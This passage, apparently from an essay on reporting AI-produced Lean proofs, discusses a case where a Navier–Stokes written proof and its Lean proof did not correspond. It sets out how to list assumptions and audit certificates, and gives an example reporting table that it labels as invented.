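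A Lean proof may also certify something other than the manuscript it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written proof and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two proofs do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

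If a Lean proof covers only a manuscript's final theorem, the theorem has a certificate and counts towards the yield, but the written argument is still unchecked. A report on a collection of manuscripts with Lean proofs should therefore state whether the proofs cover only the final theorem or each step of the manuscript.

### Listing the assumptions

Two systems can have the same yield and precision while relying on very different assumptions. Lean's axiom check misses some of these assumptions, such as the published results that the LeBrun–Salamon formalization relies on.

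Koomullil declares his assumptions by name, so that the axiom check reports them, and sorts them into four kinds. The examples and the last column here are illustrations:

| Kind of assumption | Example | What a sceptic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's three standard axioms | `propext` | Use a different logic |
| Mathematical placeholder | A theorem that still lacks a Lean proof | Prove it |
| Cryptographic assumption | Nobody can forge a certain signature | Look at attempts to break it |
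| Judgement by a model or a person | A model split an answer into the right claims | Audit a sample |

Of the 46 declarations that Koomullil checked in Lean, 17 depend on no axioms. The other 29 use only the standard axioms and assumptions that he declares. Five assumptions concern judgements or data, including a model's ability to recognise a paraphrase and to decide whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim.

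Sorting the assumptions is useful because different people can deal with different kinds. A mathematician can replace a placeholder with a proof, but no proof will show that a model always recognises a paraphrase. Koomullil therefore claims only that the computation meets its specification given the model's inputs, not that a diagnosis or legal brief is correct.

Ideally, a report that lists the five judgements would also give a measured error rate for each, because small error rates can add up. If each judgement were wrong for 2% of certificates, up to 10% of certificates could depend on at least one wrong judgement.

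Reports should also include changes to the test. Koomullil's certificate for comparing answers with evidence caught every contradiction he planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers, meeting all six hypotheses he had registered. But he was using version 5 of the protocol and had rewritten hypotheses by then. Passing a revised test is weaker evidence than passing the original one, but he documents the revisions, so readers can take them into account.

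### A reporting table

The following table uses the first hypothetical system, and its failure breakdown, costs and assumptions are also invented. Checker versions should have their own row because only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the false Collatz disproof.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Denominator | 1,000 tasks, published before the run; results for each kind of task in an appendix |
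| Accepted certificates | 720 (yield 72%) |
| Abstentions and other failures | 190 abstentions, 60 rejected certificates, 30 timeouts |
| Attempts and cost | One attempt per task, limit $5; $3,100 in total, including failures |
| Checker versions | Comparator with Lean 4.35.0 and nanoda, with the exact version of each |
| Assumptions | Three standard axioms; two unproved theorems; one model judgement, wrong in 4 of 100 tests |
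| Audit method | 100 accepted certificates drawn at random; two blind reviewers; 20 planted faults, of which they found 17 |
| Audit result | 91 of 100 right (precision 91%, interval 84–95%) |
| Right and certified | About 66% of all tasks (60–69%), before correcting for missed faults |
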